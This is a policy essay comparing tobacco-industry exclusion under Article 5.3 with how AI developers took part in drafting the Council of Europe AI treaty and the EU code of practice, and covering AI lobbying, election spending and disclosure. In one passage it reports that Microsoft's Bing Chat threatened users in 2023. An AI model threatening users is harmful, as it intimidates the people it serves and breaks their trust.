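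The Philippines shows that a written rule is not enough. Its circular is at least as strict as the Dutch protocol and five years older. The difference in results may have more to do with the economy than with the wording of the rules, since it is much easier for a government to keep its distance from an industry that employs few of its voters. The Netherlands grows practically no tobacco, and in 2014, the year of the lawsuit, Philip Morris announced that it would end most production at its large Dutch factory. The Philippines has tens of thousands of growers, many of them in the home region of President Marcos.

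Putting the rule into a statute does not solve this either. Uganda did so in 2015, and Sy presents its law as a model, but Ralston, Bialous and Collin report that officials there widely regarded Article 5.3 as the health ministry's business. The title of their study, "That is a Ministry of Health thing", quotes an interviewee.

### Why other ministries stay outside

Finance ministries need revenue from cigarettes, agriculture ministries are supposed to support farmers, and trade ministries promote exports. Their staff usually learn about Article 5.3 from a health ministry that has no authority over them. In several Indian states, participants said that other departments gave the policy low priority and that trained staff soon moved to new posts.

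These ministries are also used to consulting the businesses they regulate, and generally consider this good government. For *‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’*, Hirpa, Ralston and Deressa (2022) interviewed 21 people in Ethiopia, including officials in finance, trade and customs. Some thought the industry had a right to take part. The state had owned the country's tobacco monopoly until recently, so dealing with the company was a long-standing habit. Yet Ethiopia has one of the six best scores in the 2025 index, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the ranking.

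The companies also have information that officials want. Fooks and colleagues report that Norway's finance ministry used industry figures on smuggling to help set tobacco tax, despite doubts about their accuracy. Many governments require officials to estimate the costs of a new regulation, and the companies readily supply these estimates. According to TabakNee, at least 20 countries in the 2025 index worked with the industry against smuggling through formal agreements, training or joint operations.

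The most promising remedy is to give these ministries an alternative to the companies' help, such as independent data on smuggling. By its own account, Brazil's treaty commission, which includes officials from across the government, has successfully countered industry lobbying of other departments by stepping in when a specific dispute arises. This approach seems more likely to work than a circular every few years, because it reaches officials while they are making the decision. The Dutch finance ministry's annual meeting is a sensible compromise for any remaining contact with the companies.

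### Does Article 5.3 change outcomes?

There is fairly good evidence that rules under Article 5.3 can change what officials do. Dutch ministries stopped holding general policy talks with tobacco companies, the Philippine customs bureau ended a partnership, and Indian schools turned down sponsorship. Nobody has shown that these changes lead to stronger laws or less smoking. Even Ralston, Bialous and Collin, who support Article 5.3, say there is limited evidence that national measures work.

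Some researchers are more confident. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* calls Article 5.3 "an essential foundation to progress" and cites the United Kingdom, which has both strict tobacco laws and high compliance with the article. But a government that is serious about reducing smoking is likely to adopt both, so the combination does not show that one caused the other. Britain had banned most tobacco advertising and smoking in enclosed workplaces before the Article 5.3 guidelines existed.

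Bhojani and colleagues cite research that links high levels of interference in several countries with weaker tobacco control and more smoking. If the study relied on scores like those in the index, part of the link results from the scoring method, because the compilers count a delayed or weakened law as interference. There are also exceptions, such as the United States, which has one of the worst scores in the 2025 index although only about one in ten American adults smokes cigarettes.

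The evidence from New Zealand is inconclusive. It passed its strictest law with almost no protection against tobacco industry influence, so Article 5.3 measures are not necessary for a strong law. They might have made the law more durable, but that is a guess. Daily smoking stopped falling in the two years after the change of government, and some campaigners blame the new government's approach. The law's repealed measures had never taken effect, so their repeal cannot directly explain why smoking stopped falling.

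India offers the best chance to test whether Article 5.3 policies work. Its states adopted them at different times from 2015, and some still have none. Researchers could compare enforcement and smoking rates before and after each adoption, using the states without a policy as a control. They would need to separate the states where the committee met from those that never carried out the order, because policies that were never carried out could make Article 5.3 look ineffective.

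## Who took part in writing Europe's AI treaty and code of practice

Tobacco companies lost their formal role in the treaty talks after two days of public hearings. Two European organisations have given AI developers a more regular place in writing the rules for their industry. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI between 2022 and 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then organised the drafting of a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models.

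### The treaty's open beginning

The Council of Europe started with a preparatory committee, which worked from 2019 to 2021. Drawing on interviews with participants, Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that only member states could take decisions, but NGOs, academics and companies could speak, submit papers and join the working groups. A 2021 consultation received 260 responses. Most respondents supported a binding treaty, though some, especially from companies, feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation. A critic of the later process, writing in Verfassungsblog (2023), recalls that NGOs attended every meeting for two years and made substantial progress, though they did not get everything they wanted.

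A new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty itself. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, companies and trade associations could take part if they had a partnership agreement with the Council of Europe, while NGOs and universities needed the committee to admit them as observers. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica took part at some point.

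Hoxtell thinks the admission procedure, which required every member state to agree, probably kept some groups out. But at meetings in September 2022 and January 2023, the committee heard six applicants, including Fair Trials and the European Consumer Organisation, and admitted them all. It also decided at those meetings that observers would not take part in drafting the treaty.

### How drafting moved to states alone

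The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the official record of the September meeting, lists a decision to create a drafting group made up only of "potential Parties", meaning states and the EU. It does not identify who proposed the group. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation with observer status, reported in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States proposed it, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom. According to the ICC, the committee never formally approved the proposal, but the minutes then presented it as approved.

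*Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence zero draft*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, gives a similar account taken from the news site Euractiv, in which anonymous sources attribute the wording of the minutes to American pressure on the Council of Europe's secretariat. ICC's version is useful support because the change shut out businesses too, so the federation was not simply repeating the NGOs' complaint.

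Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to rejoin the drafting or at least observe it without speaking. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that four member states supported closer observation. ICC names Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic, but adds that every country agreed to keep the drafting closed after the UK and the EU recommended it. The states therefore knew in January that they were keeping the drafting closed, whatever had happened in September.

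Schneider's two main reasons were that outsiders had already contributed to the preparatory work and that they could still influence the text. Each drafting group meeting would fall between two plenary sessions that observers could attend. Within days of a drafting meeting, observers would receive the new wording with an explanation of the changes, and could propose amendments. Officials whom Hoxtell interviewed added that a smaller group would work faster, and that states, whose positions had been leaking to the press, would speak more frankly in it.

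This compromise was reasonable on paper, but the committee did not keep to it for long. It held no plenary between 2 June and 24 October 2023. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that states planned four or five informal drafting meetings before the next plenary. Hoxtell found that observers had too little time to comment on drafts, and that NGOs often repeated their written points aloud in plenary to make sure delegates noticed them. The drafting group's papers were also confidential, so organisations could not easily consult their members about a clause.

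### The dispute over private companies

The most contentious question was whether the treaty should cover companies that develop or use AI for their own purposes. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and contractors acting for them. In mid-2023 it proposed a compromise, an "opt-in" that would let a government declare "the extent to which this Convention shall apply" to other companies in its territory. The Commission preferred an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. An opt-out would have forced the United States to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

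American negotiators told Hoxtell that they lacked the domestic authority to promise more. Congress had not agreed on an AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan, Israel and the UK sided with the United States. By January 2024 the talks had stalled, and the United States and its allies were threatening not to sign, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

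The EU had little to lose by giving way, because its own AI Act would regulate companies in Europe whatever the treaty contained. Germany, France, Spain and several other members cared more about getting many countries to join than about an ambitious text. The NGOs therefore lacked support from the governments most likely to hold out for a stronger clause.

In the final text, Article 3 applies the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each Party must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. Hoxtell treats this as a victory for the opt-in and credits the Commission with adding the duty to declare. That is broadly right, though the final clause requires governments to do something about private companies, which the American proposal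 of 2023 would not have done.

AI companies did surprisingly little to bring this about in Strasbourg, where the talks took place. Hoxtell found that they said little because they realised early that the treaty would hardly affect them, and fewer came to the plenaries after the committee released a full working draft in July 2023. Their associations were more active in Washington. On 24 January 2024, during the deadlocked session, three American technology trade groups wrote to Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, to oppose any binding standards for private industry. In the letter, published by SIIA (2024), one of the three, they warned against handing American regulatory power to "an unelected European body".

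The letter cannot explain the American position, because the delegation had held it since the start of the talks. Companies may well have lobbied in Washington before then. But a government that had no AI law and wanted to protect a leading industry could have reached the same position without their help.

### What civil society did in response

In a joint letter in July 2023, the excluded groups told the chair that they "deeply regret" the states' decision and called for stronger safeguards, as ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) recounts. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* reprints two demands from a later joint open letter: that the treaty cover companies and public bodies equally, and that it contain no blanket exemption for national security. Statewatch published the first draft and governments' comments on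 it, so outsiders could see some of what the states were arguing about.

On 23 October 2023, the day before the plenaries resumed, seven members of the US House of Representatives also asked Blinken to support full participation by NGOs and a treaty that covered the private sector. Their letter cites Euractiv's report that the United States had asked for NGOs to be excluded (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2023). The American delegation did not change its position on either point.

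The committee approved the text in March 2024. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024) records a statement from ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, expressing concern about the content and the process. Equinet (2024), a network of 48 official equality bodies, made its own submission, which criticised the treaty's incomplete coverage of companies, national security exemption, lack of clear criteria for banning the most harmful uses of AI, and weak provisions for independent oversight. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) also regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The EU's data protection supervisor called the treaty a "missed opportunity", as CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty* reports.

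NGOs had some effect on the text. Hoxtell credits them with Article 16, which requires governments to assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with a line saying that national security activities must still respect international law. The second claim is easier to believe, because the chair's first draft of September 2022 already had a chapter on impact assessment. On that subject, the NGOs probably helped to keep or improve a duty that was there before the drafting closed. They may have influenced it earlier, since that draft followed the preparatory committee's proposals.

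The same draft defined some practices that governments might prohibit, including certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring, whereas the final treaty leaves prohibitions to each country. The closed drafting may not have caused this change, since some delegations had asked for fewer binding rules and a focus on the public sector while observers were still present.

### Signatures and ratifications

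The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, the UK, Canada, Japan, Israel and Switzerland. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

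Only three signatories had declared how they would treat private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The tobacco treaty gained its 40 ratifications within eighteen months of its adoption. Comparing the two treaties is slightly unfair, since one EU ratification covers 27 countries, but the governments that weakened the AI treaty by insisting on the flexible clause have not yet ratified it.

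### How the EU organised its code of practice

The AI Act became law in 2024 and sets broad duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. All these companies must document their models and have a copyright policy. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. The code of practice describes in more detail how companies can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

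In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to draft the code as chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with identifying risks, reducing them, and companies' internal governance. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities and NGOs could attend meetings and comment in writing on successive drafts, but the chairs decided what went into the text.

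Companies that made the models had extra access. They met the chairs in separate workshops, and the leading American firms also had bilateral meetings and an exclusive look at the latest version of the text, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Google's staff could discuss a clause with the people writing it, and perhaps see the revised wording first, while a small digital rights group could comment on a published draft along with a thousand others.

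### What changed between the drafts

The chairs issued drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The third draft had two commitments for all model providers and 16 more for those whose models posed systemic risks. It replaced the "key performance indicators", measures for checking whether a company had kept its commitments, with reporting duties. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the chairs warned participants not to expect the indicators back.

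The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has ten commitments on systemic risk, down from 16 partly because the chairs merged some of them. The copyright chapter has five measures, including one to respect website owners' refusals when collecting data, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

The sharpest argument was over fundamental rights. The chairs removed risks to these rights from the list that every provider of a highly capable model had to assess. They reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot foresee, so the businesses that build products with it should answer for violations. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports in *EU's General Purpose AI Code* that human rights groups widely condemned this as a "downgrading". Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected. The final code kept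 fundamental rights off the compulsory list but told companies to look for other systemic risks as well. A developer might therefore have to consider large-scale discrimination, but has considerable room to decide that it is not a systemic risk.

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group in Brussels that investigates corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl published a joint report on the process in April 2025. They argued that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had used privileged access to weaken the code, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to innovation in the EU. The American government's mission to the EU also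 wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

There is strong evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that this changed particular clauses. Meta attacked the second draft in a paper, and the third draft was less demanding in some respects, but Meta could have sent that paper without any special meetings. The chairs also had to turn a long list of proposals into something companies could carry out, and might have dropped the performance indicators for that reason alone.

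The Commission was open about working closely with the companies. Its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a tool "designed to help industry comply". IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, inviting companies to sign: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs". The Act also gives the companies a special position. It lets the Commission invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up codes, while NGOs, academics and others may "support the process".

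The practical argument for this was that a voluntary code achieves very little if no large developer signs it, and that the chairs needed to know which tests a company could run and which records it kept. The chairs also emphasized practicality when they explained their drafts publicly, for example by presenting the transparency form as an easy way for signatories to keep the required information in one place. But none of this required showing some companies a text that other participants could not see. The Commission could have consulted the companies on more equal terms, because the Act lets it impose common rules if a code is late or inadequate.

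### Who signed

The companies that had supposedly shaped the code did not immediately accept it. A day after its publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft later signed, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

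Meta's refusal to sign suggests that access did not let companies dictate the text. Their influence may still have been large, because the chairs needed signatures, and this gave every large developer some leverage over them until the last draft. The Act's duties apply to Meta whether it signs or not.

### Comparison with the tobacco talks

| | Tobacco treaty, 2000–2003 | AI treaty, 2022–2024 | EU code, 2024–2025 |
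|---|---|---|---|
| Access for NGOs | Formal sessions, but few informal ones | Plenaries, with a right to speak; no place in the drafting group | Working groups and written comments |
| Access for industry | Hearings in October 2000, then no formal role | Much the same as NGOs | Working groups, plus separate workshops and meetings |
| Coordination among NGOs | One alliance with a secretariat, daily meetings and agreed positions | Joint letters and statements | Joint statements and a joint report |
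| Pressure on named governments | Daily awards, protests and lobbying in capitals | Press leaks and a letter from members of Congress | Very little; critics named companies and the Commission |

The NGOs in Strasbourg had at least as much formal access as the Alliance did. They could address the plenary and propose wording, and they had sat in the preparatory working groups. But unlike the Alliance in Geneva, they had no large group of delegates who needed their help. The Commission and the United States dominated the AI talks and had plenty of lawyers, and the Commission negotiated for the EU's smaller members.

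The delegates were also less likely than the health officials in Geneva to be natural allies of the NGOs. Health officials had reason to want less tobacco use, but the Council of Europe asked governments to send experts in digital policy and AI law, who had no comparable reason to want less AI. This helps explain why closing the drafting group hurt NGOs more than companies, though the rule applied equally to both. Companies could expect the American delegation to defend a position they liked without being there themselves.

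Neither organisation treated the industry's interests as irreconcilable with its own work. The Council of Europe has since signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in AI (Council of Europe, 2026). A similar partnership with a tobacco company would go against the Article 5.3 guidelines, as would a voluntary code for tobacco companies like the EU's for AI, although the EU's code supplements a binding law instead of replacing one.

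Civil society groups coordinated more loosely in the AI talks than in the tobacco talks. Their letters consistently supported covering companies and limiting the national security exemption, but they came months apart, while the Alliance's newsletter had come out daily. The confidentiality of the drafts and the range of subjects, from policing to consumer protection, made a common position harder to maintain. Even at the final session, Equinet joined only part of ENNHRI's statement.

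Public pressure suffered most from the closed drafting, because campaigners could not see what each delegation was doing and had little to base a daily award on. Euractiv's leaks provided some of this information, and the letter from Congress shows that naming a government could still get attention in its capital. But the letter did no more to change the United States' position than the Alliance's awards had. In Brussels, campaigners had no national delegations to shame, because independent experts wrote the code. The American government pressed hardest in public, and it wanted a weaker code.

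## Whether AI developers should be excluded from policymaking

A government that applied the tobacco approach to AI would give developers no part in making policy, unlike the EU, which involved them in its code of practice, and would deal with them only as needed to regulate them. Developers could still publish their views and would still have to answer a regulator's questions.

The tobacco guidelines imply an argument for this kind of exclusion, with three premises:

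1. The industry's interest conflicts with the aim of the policy.
2. Disclosing the conflict is not enough to manage it.
3. Governments can make good policy without the industry.

The case for excluding AI developers fails if their interests don't conflict with the public's, because policy then needs no protection from them. It also fails if disclosure works, since that is a milder remedy, or if governments make worse policy on their own, since exclusion could then do more harm than the influence it removes.

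### What the critics propose

Several critics of the AI industry compare it to the tobacco industry, but they don't go as far as calling for its exclusion from policymaking. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) come closest in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They ask readers to imagine a health policy conference funded by tobacco companies, and argue that policymakers who followed Article 5.3 would not turn to its speakers for advice. They think machine learning conferences are in much the same position. They also quote Daniel Goldberg, who writes on public health ethics and prefers "sequestration" (cutting ties between companies and professionals) to disclosing those ties.

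But *The Grey Hoodie Project* is about universities. Abdalla and Abdalla want researchers who study how technology affects society to be financially independent, and would probably still let companies fund technical work. They do not ask governments to stop consulting the companies.

Other critics want less than exclusion. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accuse the AI industry of repeating the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, but they propose 15 regulatory goals for producing better evidence about AI's risks. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, write that they are "not advocating an absolute firewall" even between companies and universities. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes the large developers' influence on policy as regulatory capture,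 in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulators, but recommends that workers and AI companies both lobby, with equal representation. The campaigners who attacked the EU code complained mainly about the industry's privileged access.

The full argument for a rule like Article 5.3 for AI developers may be right, but it is reconstructed from the tobacco guidelines because none of these works proposes such a rule.

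### How far the interests conflict

The conflict is clear for tobacco. Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, so policy aims to make people quit, which costs the companies money.

Most AI policy has a different aim. Governments want AI to be safer and fairer, but they also want people to use it, for example in medicine and science. A developer can therefore do well even if the policy succeeds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares this to seat belts. The American car industry opposed a requirement to fit them, but belts did not make cars less useful or put the manufacturers out of business. Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that most people think the big technology companies have done more good than harm, and that AI's harms are harder to trace than a death from smoking.

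Developers' interests still conflict with the public's on many specific questions. A developer that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. One that must publish the sources of its training data may face copyright claims. In both cases the developer bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals cannot "opt out" of AI's effects on society, whereas a smoker can greatly reduce the risk by quitting. This strengthens the case for protecting AI policy from developers' commercial interests, because many of the people at risk never chose the product.

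The depth of the conflict therefore depends on what a government is trying to do. A government deciding how developers should report accidents has a good deal in common with them. But a halt to the training of more powerful models would require developers to give up their main business, so the conflict over that policy is about as deep as it is for tobacco. The tobacco guidelines could declare a single "irreconcilable" conflict because nearly all tobacco policy has the same aim. A similar declaration for AI would be true of only some policies.

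### Lobbying and election spending

AI lobbying in Washington has grown quickly. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier. The count includes anyone who reported the subject even once, and many of these lobbyists' clients use AI but do not develop it. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

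The newer developers spend less, but their budgets are growing faster. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that in 2025 OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying, up almost 70%, and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, up more than 330%. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

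These totals do not show what the companies asked for, and a company can lobby for a stricter rule as well as against one. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls, among other issues.

Much more money went into the congressional elections of November 2026. AI developers, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

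The AI industry has funded networks on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

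The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

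These results are good evidence that developers are trying to influence policy but poor evidence that they succeed. They don't settle whether developers have influence, because a campaign fund can also work by frightening politicians. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulations it disliked. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in election results.

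### Do divisions among developers matter?

The split between the two networks is probably the best argument against treating developers as a single interest. A government that had excluded all developers would also have shut out a company that was paying to promote stronger safeguards.

Tobacco companies have disagreed about regulation too. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes, while its main rivals opposed it, complaining that its limits on advertising would protect Marlboro's lead. A company may support a rule, even a good one, because it already complies or because complying would cost its competitors more, and officials cannot easily tell these motives from public spirit.

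A developer's support for regulation can also fade. Altman came to Washington a few years ago in favour of broad AI regulation, and Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasts this with the industry's more recent efforts to avoid it. Public disagreement between developers is useful to officials because each company has a reason to point out the weaknesses in the other's case. But officials can get most of this benefit from a public hearing, without giving either company a place on the committee that writes the rules.

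### Is disclosure enough?

Governments tried disclosure before they turned to excluding tobacco companies from policymaking. Disclosure was weak because companies had often hidden their links to the people who spoke for them.

AI companies have extensive ties to researchers, many of them hard to see. In 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla examined the computer science faculty of four leading universities, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among professors whose funding they could establish, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company. The figure rose to 84% when they also counted past jobs and funding during graduate study. For professors who had published on AI ethics, the figures were 58% and 97%.

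The 97% figure is less striking than it sounds, because it means 32 of 33 people and leaves out 16 others whose ties were unknown. An old internship also counts the same as a current grant, so Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses that he once interned at Google, has a tie by this standard. He and his co-author think that academics who need money gradually adjust their questions to suit their funders, but they do not claim that the companies set out to corrupt anyone.

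Casper and colleagues give an example closer to policymaking. In 2024, seventeen researchers published an article arguing that far-reaching AI regulation should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Five of them had company positions that the article did not mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. The publisher later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. A legislator could easily have taken the article for purely academic advice.

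Casper and colleagues also argue that companies control much of the evidence that such a standard would require. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Demanding more evidence before regulation is therefore convenient for a company that can withhold it. Tobacco and oil companies made similar demands, and Casper and colleagues set old and new quotations side by side to show the resemblance. Evidence on a new risk is sometimes thin, however, so the resemblance does not prove bad faith.

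The most thorough test of disclosure comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It found ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of the published papers disclosed the editor's ties.

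Most of these ties were collaborations, such as writing a paper with a company's employee, which many academics would not consider a conflict of interest. The results may also differ for AI. Still, they show that disclosure works badly when authors decide for themselves what to disclose and nobody checks. This supports stricter disclosure at least as much as exclusion, since journals could audit authors and retract papers with undisclosed ties.

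A better argument against relying on disclosure is that companies can shape a field by choosing whom to fund, which Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues call "industrial selection". A company funds honest researchers whose methods or interests already suit it, and they then publish more, win promotion and become editors. Even if they all declare their grants and every paper is sound, the field leans towards the questions the company prefers. Readers can discount a paper with a declared sponsor, but they cannot see the studies that nobody funded. The remedy is public research money and independent access to company data.

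In open lobbying, by contrast, an official who meets someone from OpenAI knows whom the visitor works for. The danger is that nobody else hears the conversation, and publishing a record of it would remove much of that danger. Disclosure therefore works best for developers' own lobbyists, who are also the easiest to cover with an exclusion rule. It works worst for the academics and advocacy groups that such a rule might miss.

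### Can governments make good policy without developers?

By the time governments negotiated the tobacco treaty, several countries had already tried its main measures. None of these measures depended on a cigarette company's advice, so governments lost little expertise by excluding the industry.

Nobody has a comparable list for AI. Researchers are still working out how to test whether a model is dangerous, and a test that works on this year's models may not work on next year's. Developers also know things about their models that nobody else does, which is a problem for any regulator.

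Casper and colleagues think governments should respond to this uncertainty by regulating sooner, starting with rules that help them gather information. A government can require developers to document a model's risks before anyone knows the right limit on those risks. This weakens the case for involving developers in policymaking, because a government can decide for itself what it wants to know. It may still need to ask companies whether a particular record exists or what a test would cost.

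Some evidence suggests that companies contribute less than their reputation for expertise implies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues note that this fits badly with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

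These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. They also suggest that regulators could find most of the published research without the companies' help. But citations point to material that is already public, and a developer's most useful contribution may be an internal test result or a practical objection that cites nothing. The sample also included businesses that don't develop AI. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so the industry as a whole documents its case better than its members' own comments suggest.

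Governments probably don't need developers to set the aims of AI policy, choose its general form or decide how much risk to accept. The case for exclusion is weakest for detailed technical requirements, because governments are more likely to make mistakes if they write these without any comment from the people who would have to carry them out. But developers can comment on a published draft without helping to write it.

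### California's lesson from tobacco

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI models and asked for advice on regulating AI. Bommasani and colleagues delivered the final report in June 2025. They studied tobacco as one of several historical cases and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which governments make companies more transparent and have outsiders check what they say.

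Supporters of exclusion rely on the early history of American tobacco regulation. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but in public they emphasised doubt. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a proposal in South Dakota to print a skull and crossbones on packets. Lawsuits revealed the full extent of what the companies had known and ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them more than $200 billion over 25 years.

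Bommasani and colleagues conclude that developers should have to publish information about their models' risks. They also recommend independent testing, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They would keep developers involved in policymaking because they consider developers' expertise useful. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and that it is too early to know whether AI companies will keep their public commitments.

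This is a sensible lesson for a period in which companies know much more than governments do. It is less complete as a lesson from tobacco, because secrecy was only part of the problem. The US Surgeon General publicly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, two years before the feeble warning, yet the companies could still persuade legislators to do very little about a publicly known risk. Article 5.3 exists largely because of this kind of lobbying, which independent testing would not have prevented.

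The report also mentions the tactic of using weak federal rules to block stronger state ones. Leading the Future's campaign for a national rulebook that overrides state laws could have the same effect if the national rules are weak. Transparency would help voters notice this, but it would not restore state legislators' powers.

Some of the people behind the report also had ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues had criticised the earlier article for omitting the company positions of five authors, including Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leaders, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser. The California report lists both under Stanford University. These ties are a reason to look carefully at its preference for working with companies. But its recommendations would impose real duties on developers, and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of stricter AI regulation, reviewed the draft.

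### Civil society groups with AI money

An exclusion rule that covered groups funded by AI developers would also affect some of the industry's critics. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections, which leaves the group free to campaign on policy. The group argues for stricter regulation, so it is hardly the kind of front group that tobacco companies created. But a government that excluded Anthropic's lobbyists and welcomed a group funded by Anthropic would remove only the more obvious part of the company's influence.

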